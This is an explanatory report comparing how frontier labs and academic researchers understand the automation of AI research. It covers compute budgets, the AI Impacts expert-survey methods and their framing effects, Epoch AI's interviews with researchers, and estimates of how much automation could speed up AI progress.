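# What AI labs and academic researchers mean by automating AI research

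## What labs and universities mean by AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Automating AI research is now a stated goal of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). These companies already use their current models to help build the next ones.

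The work is called AI R&D, for research and development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a workshop of lab staff, academics and officials, defines it as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including data collection and even chip design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The core of both definitions is choosing ideas, running experiments and training models.

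AI researchers disagree about when their work will be automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the main AI conferences, and they typically put the automation of the AI researcher's job decades away. The two groups may picture different work when they hear "AI research". Or one group may be wrong, since lab staff have reasons to talk up their products and most academics have not seen the unreleased models.

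### One project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if training began with the easier documents. Testing this idea and using the result takes six steps.

The project starts with ideation, which means choosing the problem and forming the hypothesis. In a frontier lab, research scientists do most of this. Toner and colleagues describe these scientists' tasks as including coming up with hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting surprising results and dividing up compute (the amount of computation available for experiments and training). The hunch about easy documents is one of many in the company, and there is limited compute, so somebody has to guess which ones to test. Research taste is the ability to make good guesses before the results are in. In a university group, the hunch usually belongs to a doctoral student,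 who talks it over with a supervisor and worries more than a lab scientist would about whether someone has already published it.

The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing a model to train, a standard training order for comparison, and a measurement that will settle the question. A lab scientist can plan a series of experiments that starts with a small model, moves to a larger one if the effect holds, and eventually reaches something near the size of the company's product. The student can plan only experiments that will finish on the department's machines.

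Implementation is writing, running and debugging the code for the experiment. In a university group, the student does this. Labs employ research engineers for it, though their role overlaps a good deal with that of research scientists. The engineers also look for efficiency gains, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. They increasingly hand parts of this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision.

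For the student, running an experiment often just means waiting in the queue for a shared cluster and then starting a program. At a lab's scale, it is a job in its own right. Chan and colleagues describe engineers who spread an experiment over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in during the run, relying partly on rules of thumb.

The researchers then analyze whether the model learned more and, if so, whether the order of the documents or some accident of the setup caused it. Scientists in labs and students at universities both do this work.

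The last step is deciding what to do with the result. A lab decides whether to use the new training order in its next big model. OpenAI writes that people there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. In a university group, the student and supervisor decide whether the result is worth writing up, and outside reviewers then decide whether it should be published.

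*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides the cycle at nearly the same points into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. O\*NET is a standard database that describes American jobs as lists of tasks. The paper breaks the six phases into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt, so it is an informed guess at what lab staff do. Even so, many of the tasks, such as keeping large computing clusters working or keeping a public service running, have no place in a typical university group.

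### Compute, teams, products and judges

Labs and universities differ most in compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other exploratory work. The pattern was similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, with about 23% going to final runs at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai. The OpenAI split is uncertain because it relies on press reports of total spending and on Epoch AI's estimates of what each released model cost to train. It also measures spending rather than computation, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so exploration's share of the computation would be smaller. But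 even if final runs took twice the estimated share of spending, about 80% would still have gone to exploration. Research at a frontier lab is therefore mostly trying things out, and it costs billions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though that total has to cover serving customers as well as research.

A university researcher has about four GPUs, the graphics processors on which most people train neural networks. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that they usually had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or weeks for the better-off. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting cloud machines. The sample is small and was recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, but *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing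 Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar number. It examined papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT or Llama) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only about one paper in six stated a GPU count. When Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers against their first authors' recollections, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, though most projects still used between one and eight.

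By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four A100s, a respectable academic setup, at $85,000. At that rate, the OpenAI researcher's inference would cost as much as the academic machine in roughly 140 days, not counting training runs.

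Teams are harder to compare, because a lab's model is the joint product of a great many paper-sized projects. Hao and colleagues report a median of five authors per paper, and the first authors they surveyed reported a median of four people who really contributed and a median project length of 123 days. OpenAI says its researchers have to design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the winning ideas into a core training run, and that a failure at any step can delay the rest of the work. It uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI system that could replace a four-person paper team would not necessarily be able to replace that organization, though it might replace many of the people in it.

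Companies and universities also differ in what they produce. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey of the field, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. The count uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, and state-of-the-art performance is one of the grounds for inclusion, which favors organizations with the most compute. But academia accounted for 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, and industry for 11.5%.

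Only 13.3% of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues classified dealt with pre-training, the large initial phase in which a model learns from bulk data. Nearly half dealt with inference, meaning the behavior and use of a model after training. The models that appeared most often were from the Llama family, which Meta trains and releases. So a good deal of published AI research starts from a model that a company has already finished, while labs do research to make the next one.

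A lab tests whether a change raises a score on its evaluations at an acceptable cost, and its managers and senior researchers then decide what to do with it. A conference sends a paper to other researchers, who review whether its claim is new, sound and interesting. Lab research may be somewhat easier to automate because a machine can read a score more easily than it can satisfy reviewers. But Epoch AI's researchers point out that real lab work can mean coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. Scores are most useful in the middle of the research cycle. Before an expensive large run, researchers have to use their own judgment to decide whether a promising small result justifies it.

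### Where the contrast is too simple

So far this has been a comparison of two pure types, and actual researchers are messier.

Companies and academic institutions publish about the same number of foundation-model papers per institution. In the data of Hao and colleagues, 163 companies account for 1,425 papers and 611 academic institutions for 4,851. Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university. GPU counts in these papers did not differ strongly between academia and industry, which complicates the compute comparison, although industry dominates the top of the range when Hao and colleagues measure processing speed instead. The GPU finding also covers only what companies choose to publish, and they withhold a lot. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 released no training code. The most influential company papers may be getting rarer. Stanford HAI counts 19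 industry papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 and six among those of 2024, though the later list could still change as citations build up.

Academics also do plenty of engineering. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' paper is about making training run faster on limited hardware, the same kind of work a lab's research engineer does. They benchmarked nearly 3,000 configurations over about 2,000 GPU-hours. Their best settings cut the estimated time to train Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, from 41 days to 18 on four A100s.

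Universities also differ in how much compute they have. One respondent in the same survey expected a shared Swiss system with 10,000 H100s, a newer and faster chip, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop. Companies vary as much: MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year, about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's figure. Compute may also not be what academics lack most. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues report a large survey of American AI researchers on this question and describe the responses as "contrary to popular narratives" about compute as the main barrier.

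Researchers also move between universities and companies. BCG (2026), a consultancy, calls the boundary between university and commercial labs porous and warns universities about losing their best researchers to recruiters. A student who wrote papers last year may be tuning training runs at a company this year, and her idea of AI research presumably changes with the job. Surveys of conference authors will therefore include company staff as well as professors. About 22% of the foundation-model papers collected by Hao and colleagues had a senior author in industry.

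### Reference work and the timing gap

Forecasters asked when AI will do AI research may have different work in mind. A lab engineer might picture AI turning a hunch into an improvement merged into the codebase, with people still choosing the direction. OpenAI describes its planned automated researcher as working under human supervision. A conference author might picture AI doing everything from finding an open question to answering the reviewers, with no human in charge. Lab staff and surveyed academics also give different dates for automated AI research.

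Two questions follow. Do the two groups forecast different things? And how much of the timing gap does that explain?

The differences between labs and universities don't by themselves show that their researchers mean different work by "AI research." A professor may well picture a frontier lab when she fills in a survey, and a lab scientist who trained at a university may still think of research as producing papers. Even if the two groups do picture different work, that may not explain the gap between their forecasts. It could explain a gap of decades only if one group's picture includes a step, missing from the other's, that is much harder to automate than the rest. If AI systems could carry out a lab's whole research loop in 2028, for example, some part of academic research outside that loop would have to take decades longer to automate.

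## What the AI Impacts surveys asked and what authors answered

Most claims about when academics expect AI to do AI research are based on one series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines would reach various milestones, some of which concern AI research itself. In 2023, the authors' estimates for those milestones ranged from 2028 to after 2050. The same survey can support an early date or a late one, so the wording of each question matters.

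### Who answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML only, and 738 people (17%) replied. The 2016 survey covered the same two conferences and had 352 respondents.

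In 2023 AI Impacts paid respondents $50 or an equivalent. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. AI Impacts estimates that the median respondent finished in 16 minutes. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. The answers are quick guesses by people who know the technology but mostly haven't studied the question. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill.

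To find out who had not replied, the survey team looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources. The biggest difference was in affiliation, with industry researchers 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate.

### How three answers become one date

The two broadest milestones in the survey are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is reached when the same holds for every occupation. Respondents were told to judge both by feasibility and to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

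AI Impacts asked about these and all other milestones in two formats and assigned each respondent to one at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they estimated how likely the milestone was to be reached within three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues then fit a curve F(t) to each person's three pairs, where F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived t years after the survey. They use a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and gives a curve that starts at zero and climbs toward 100%. They choose the parameters that minimize Σ(p − F(t))², the squared gap between the stated and fitted probabilities, summed over the three pairs.

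AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year. With N respondents, the aggregate probability for year t is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this average curve the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

The headline date can be far from what any respondent believes. Suppose half the respondents are sure a milestone will arrive by 2040 and the other half are sure it won't arrive before 2200. The average probability is then 50% from 2040 to 2200, so if a few respondents changed their minds, the headline date could move by 160 years.

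Something like this happened with FAOL. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the probabilities individual curves gave for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. When he reproduced the original method, the aggregate reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (Grace and colleagues got 2116) and 80% only in 2843. The aggregate FAOL date falls between two opposing groups, and probably few people hold it. Opinion on HLMI was also lopsided, but it did not split into two groups like this.

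The gamma curve also fits some answers poorly, because a curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced it with a curve that passes through all three points, and the aggregate hardly changed. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed the aggregate a lot, and he is "quite uncertain" which is better.

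Averaging the years directly would be worse because some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. This is presumably why, in the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Half the respondents got the fixed-years questions, none of which went beyond 2073. The 2116 date for FAOL therefore comes partly from the shape of the fitted curves beyond that year.

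### What the questions said about AI research

Four of the 2023 questions are directly about automating AI research. Three are about tasks, and the fourth is about the occupation "AI researcher". About 250 people answered each task question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives the distances in years for the harder tasks.

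| Milestone | What people supply | What counts as success | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | A one-sentence description of the task | A better score on a benchmark chosen beforehand | 2028 (about 5 years) |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | The published study | The standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 (12 years) |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | A one-sentence research question | A paper that a leading conference could accept | 2042 (19 years) |
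| "AI researcher" as an occupation | Nothing | Machines do the job better and more cheaply than people | Between 2050 and 2116 |

The last date is a range because Grace and colleagues plot it on a chart without printing the year. On the chart, it falls after the dates for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (2050) and for "surgeon", but before the date for FAOL.

For the task questions, "feasible" meant that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A professor who followed this instruction pictured a company's resources rather than her own department's. But the product she had to picture was a conference paper, which is a university's measure of success.

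The paper task also left out the start of the research cycle, because a person had already come up with the research question and the machine received it in a sentence. The machine then had to design the study, run it, analyze the results and write a paper good enough to be accepted. It did not have to beat human researchers, cost less than they do, or decide which result deserved a larger experiment. A lab's managers and senior scientists use much of their judgment on that last decision.

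The mathematics question was more demanding on this point, requiring a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Respondents expected this in 22 years, three years later than the machine learning paper. Because the two questions concern different fields, the gap is weak evidence of how much time respondents thought generating ideas would add.

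The question about AI researchers as an occupation also covers the work that the paper task left out, such as repeatedly choosing good research questions. The machine had to do the job better than a person and at lower cost. AI Impacts didn't describe the job, so each respondent had to decide what it included. A professor might have included supervising students and reviewing papers, while an engineer at a company might have thought of keeping a training run going.

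The surveyed authors' date for automating the whole occupation is at least eight years later than their date for the paper task, and possibly several decades later. The survey results can't be used to divide this gap among its causes, because the occupation question adds ideation, the higher standard and the rest of the job all at once. But the same population gave quite different dates for different pieces of AI research, and the dates got later as people supplied less of the work. OpenAI's planned automated researcher would work under human supervision, so it looks closer to the paper task than to the occupation. The authors' date for the paper task is still 14 years later than OpenAI's target of 2028.

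The date for "AI researcher" is also the least stable of the four occupations' dates. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers in the fixed-probabilities format, after trimming the most extreme ones. The expected date for "AI researcher" had moved about 22 years earlier in little more than a year, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 35 years. The date for "surgeon" moved about six years, the date for "retail salesperson" moved about three and a half, and the date for "truck driver" hardly moved. The dates for the 32 tasks in both waves moved one year earlier on average. Part of the 22-year shift may reflect the release of ChatGPT between the two waves, but such an unstable date is a poor basis for measuring anyone's disagreement with the labs.

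Respondents also seem to have found the question harder than the rest. Its fixed-probabilities version was the question they skipped most often, and about one in ten left it blank.

Answers to another question may partly explain why the forecasts were so late. AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category, with 91 replies, was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes computer scientists. The physical, life and social sciences came second with 77. AI researchers may think highly of their own work, or they may have reasoned that someone has to build the machines that replace everyone else, so the builders' jobs would almost necessarily go last. People at frontier labs tend to reason the other way, because they expect that automating AI research first would speed up the automation of other work.

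### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two answer formats produced different forecasts. The fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. The results should match, because a person who thinks there's a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should express that belief whether asked for the probability or the number of years. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally.

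The raw answers, before any curve fitting, show the same thing. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 50%. Adamczewski also found the pattern in the question about retail salespeople. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while only about one in seven people in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point that late.

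The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since respondents were randomly assigned to a format and the effect appeared in all three waves. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate. Perhaps people who see a list of horizons as long as 40 or 50 years come to think of them as normal and spread their probabilities over them. It is equally possible that people asked to fill in a number of years give round numbers that are too small.

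Lab staff often name a year when they talk about AI, which is close to answering the fixed-probabilities question. The comparable survey date for HLMI would therefore be nearer 2040 than 2047. The published figures don't allow the same correction for "AI researcher", but the effect ran in the same direction across the questions.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people got the HLMI question and 774 got the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues expected similar answers, because an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can probably do every job that way too.

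| Wave | Respondents to the whole survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by how they asked the question. They don't claim to know that it is, and the preprint and the journal paper together offer several other possible explanations.

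Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But the same people also estimated, without that instruction, when four occupations would be automated, and some of those dates are early. They put "truck driver" about as far off as replicating a machine learning paper, and "retail salesperson" sooner. Fear of disruption would probably affect distant dates more than near ones, so it could still explain some of the gap. It could explain all 69 years only if respondents were very pessimistic about the century.

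Respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as mostly mental. That would help explain the late date they gave for surgeons, but not the even later date they gave for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work at a keyboard.

Or respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a society in which nobody works. Again, this explanation fits FAOL better than it fits a single job, especially one where the employer would be an AI company with strong reasons to use the machine.

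The last possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before dating FAOL, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first could well have led them to give later dates. By contrast, respondents as a group do not seem to have had the hardest tasks in mind when they dated HLMI, which covers "every task". One hint is that the aggregate date for HLMI is three years *earlier* than the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which is one of the tasks HLMI includes. Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because each dated only four of the 39 tasks and most of those who dated HLMI were not asked about that problem.

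The gap between the task and occupation forecasts may also reflect a real belief that a job is more than its tasks. A respondent could reasonably expect machines to handle every well-specified task by 2047 but take much longer to handle the loosely specified part of a job, such as deciding what is worth doing. That part also separates the paper task from the occupation.

The survey data don't show which of these explanations is right. The wording, the preamble and the earlier questions all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. No respondent answered both questions, so the consistency of individual answers can't be checked either. An experiment that changed one element at a time would settle much of this. The same problem affects the table of AI research milestones, because the paper question was in the task part of the survey and "AI researcher" was in the occupation part.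 Some of the gap between their forecast dates may come from the question format rather than from the research involved. The early dates for salespeople and truck drivers suggest that the occupation format doesn't push every answer late, but they don't rule out an effect on the "AI researcher" forecast.

Adamczewski found that writers report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a headline estimate of 37 years to HLMI and acknowledged that leaving out the FAOL answers biased it. Adamczewski instead pools the two questions and uses the median, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Pooling is a reasonable way to report the disagreement, but it does not resolve it. It also hides the distinction between doing research tasks and doing a researcher's job, which matters when comparing authors with lab staff.

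For a third, rougher estimate, AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated the rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The method does not account for the acceleration that 60% of respondents said they had seen, and it covers single areas of AI rather than all human work.

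### Academics and company researchers in the same survey

Grace and colleagues don't report separate HLMI dates for academics and people in industry, which would be the simplest way to test whether academics expect later dates. They did check whether respondents' personal data, including affiliation, was associated with when they expected HLMI to arrive. Most of it showed no statistically significant association. The exception they single out is where people took their first degree, with those who studied in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

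That is weak evidence that company and university authors gave similar dates, because the test was small. The comparison by citation count, which seems to use the same looked-up sample, covers 229 people. If the affiliation check was about as big, it would have included perhaps thirty company researchers. Answers vary so widely that a difference of several years could easily go unnoticed in a group that size.

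Company and academic researchers gave similar answers about the effects of HLMI, where figures by affiliation do appear. The median company researcher gave a 12.75% chance to an extremely good outcome, and the median academic gave 10%. Both gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

Even a proper split between industry and academia would not show what people at frontier labs think. Grace and colleagues sorted people into the two groups by their best guess from public data and didn't break industry down any further, so a scientist at OpenAI and a fraud-detection specialist at a bank would both count as industry. The survey also reached only people who had published at a major venue in the previous year, so it missed company engineers and scientists who don't publish their work. They may have the best view of how much research the newest models can do.

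The low response from industry, however, probably had little effect on the headline dates. Suppose that 22% of the non-respondents worked in industry, the share Hao and colleagues found among senior authors of foundation-model papers. Company researchers would then have made up about 13% of respondents, against about 21% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. Even if every company researcher was certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, weighting them at 21% instead of 13% would raise the aggregate probability for that year only from 50% to about 54%. The low response is a serious problem only for learning what company researchers believe.

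### The 2024 wave and the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expectations seem to have moved earlier again, as they did between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 dates are probably later than authors now expect.

All these waves asked when machines could do various kinds of work. In 2023 AI Impacts separately asked 299 authors how likely it was that the following argument was broadly correct: once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Twenty-nine percent thought it likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. An author can therefore expect machines to do most AI research without expecting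 the explosion that Good described.

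## Where researchers' hours go, in Epoch's interviews

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for an hour each and began by asking them to describe a typical working day. The AI Impacts surveys took authors about 15 minutes and asked them to date milestones that somebody else had worded. Most of Owen's participants had used AI only as a coding assistant, so the interviews are now a historical record. They still help explain why two people can agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether it will automate research.

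### Eight researchers describe their work

David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, used recent papers, professional contacts and referrals to find people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. Of the eight people he interviewed, three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen identifies them only as P1 to P8 and doesn't link their predictions to their employers, so readers can't tell whether the lab staff were more optimistic. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is better suited to that comparison because it covers a larger group of lab and university researchers.

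The participants described the familiar cycle from hypothesis to analysis, which contains smaller cycles of the same kind. For example, a researcher testing a new model design may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about its cause and design another experiment to check it. Owen also separates high-level planning (which direction to pursue) from detailed planning (which experiment to run next), partly because senior researchers often do the first and leave the second to juniors.

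Six of the eight researchers stressed that choosing the problem and forming the hypothesis are extremely important, but their accounts suggested that these steps take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. One of them, P3, expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. The senior researchers spent less time on engineering because they managed the people who did it.

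Owen inferred this pattern from what people told him, without measuring their hours. He notes that ideation is hard to time because it overlaps with reading and experiment design, and he suggested recording researchers' screens to get real figures. Two years later, Chan and colleagues still listed time-tracking software as something to develop. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how they divide their time but lacked the capacity to analyze the answers.

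### A ten-week project

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with one week of ideation, seven of implementation and two of analysis. These numbers are invented to fit Owen's description. Now suppose coding agents make implementation ten times faster and change nothing else.

| Step | Weeks before | Weeks after | Share of time before | Share of time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 1 | 1 | 10% | 27% |
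| Implementation | 7 | 0.7 | 70% | 19% |
| Analysis | 2 | 2 | 20% | 54% |
| Whole project | 10 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |

The project finishes 2.7 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the original work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Even if implementation took no time, the project would still take three weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 3.3.

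A manager could call this project 70% automated because AI now does work that used to fill seven weeks out of ten, while a professor could call it not automated because it still needed a person to choose the question and decide what the results meant. Both descriptions are accurate. Epoch AI's later ratings avoid this problem by scoring each task separately. Here, implementation might score 4 out of 5 and ideation 1.

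The difference matters a great deal when people turn their beliefs into dates. A lab engineer and a professor might both expect AI to take over implementation in 2028, analysis in 2030 and ideation in 2050. The engineer would say 2028 if asked when AI will do most AI research, while the professor would say 2050 if asked when AI will do AI research. Their answers would differ by 22 years even though their forecasts are the same. In the AI Impacts survey, the paper task would cover about nine of the ten weeks and the occupation "AI researcher" all ten.

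However, labs don't necessarily use the broader meaning of "research". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. By that division, the seven weeks that the agents compressed were mostly engineering, and a careful lab scientist would agree with the professor that most of the research remained.

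The example is oversimplified in at least one way. P8 argued that writing the code yourself, and keeping track of every decision involved, is part of doing good research on something new. If so, some of the thinking happens during the seven weeks, and a researcher who hands that work to an agent has to catch up afterwards. If analysis grew from two weeks to four as a result, the project would take 5.7 weeks and the speed-up would fall to about 1.8.

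*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) offers a rough comparison from one small, real project. It accounts for about 80 hours that a researcher spent over ten days using AI agents to generate and evaluate multiple-choice questions. Although the agents wrote all the questions, the researcher still spent most of the time on engineering, with 42 hours going to building and operating the pipeline and 8 to framing the problem.

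### What the eight expected by 2029

Owen asked participants for predictions over five years. Two were extremely optimistic and expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. One of them, P7, thought the model might also manage the next training run. Four expected assistants to keep improving but to automate few tasks fully. The last two were pessimistic, expecting AI to help with easier software work but do little for AI R&D. One of them, P1, put the gain from a coding assistant at 20 to 50% at most. Most participants said they had little confidence in their predictions.

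They agreed much more about which work would be automated first. All eight expected automation over the five years to be concentrated in implementation, with little automation of hypotheses or the analysis of results. Nobody who named deep reasoning or novelty as an obstacle expected it to ease substantially by 2029.

Owen then showed them two tasks from tests that other people were building for AI agents and asked how much of their time an agent would save if it could do such work.

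In one task, the agent had to replace attention with sparse attention in an existing model, then fine-tune and evaluate it. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and sparse attention saves compute by relating only some of them. Five of the eight researchers thought an agent that could handle experiments like this would speed up AI R&D significantly. P4, who had recently spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said it would automate 60% of their time. The other three saw little benefit, and P8 expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

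The other task was to fix a bug in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, where operations running at the same time interfered with one another. Six of the eight researchers thought an agent that could fix such errors would help meaningfully. Most would not give a number, but P3 guessed that debugging took 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. In the ten-week example, which has seven weeks of implementation, that would be about five weeks, or half the project. P8 objected that bugs with error messages are the easy kind, and that code that runs smoothly but gives wrong results is much harder to fix.

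The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that an agent able to do these tasks would speed up research much. As Owen notes, they could have been expecting the same progress in AI as everyone else, but they thought the work in the tests was a small or easy part of their job. Owen's shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), adds that six of the eight doubted AI would reach this level soon. So at least some of the disagreement was about what research consists of, though the sample is far too small to tell how much.

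### Progress when all the thinking is automated

Owen asked participants about AI that does part of the job, while the research group Forethought asked about AI that does all of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much cognitive labor, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

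Most of the five said the main limit would then be how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Small experiments would gain the most, because writing the code is usually what holds them up. But some techniques work only at large scale, so a lab can't replace every big run with many small ones.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time with full automation | Speed-up |
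|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years; 30 years | 2 years; 10 years | 1.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years; 10 years | 0.3 years; 3–4 years | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years; 10 years | 1 year; 1–2 years | 3x; 5–10x |

Forethought summarizes these answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1's figure for the first three years is lower. The five disagreed just as widely about details. One thought that eliminating every bug would make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, while two others said two to five times faster. Forethought found the five through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

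The ten-week project shows why even 900 times the labor might yield a single-digit speed-up. Suppose three of the seven weeks of implementation are spent waiting for training runs. If agents do only the other four weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks. If AI does all the human work instantly, including ideation and analysis, the project takes three weeks.

Evidence from recent agents fits this. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which research agents train models to improve their scores, the agents spent between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time waiting for training runs and grading. The benchmark is about training, so a high share is expected. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that three coding agents spent most of their time on experiments when they carried projects from idea to written paper.

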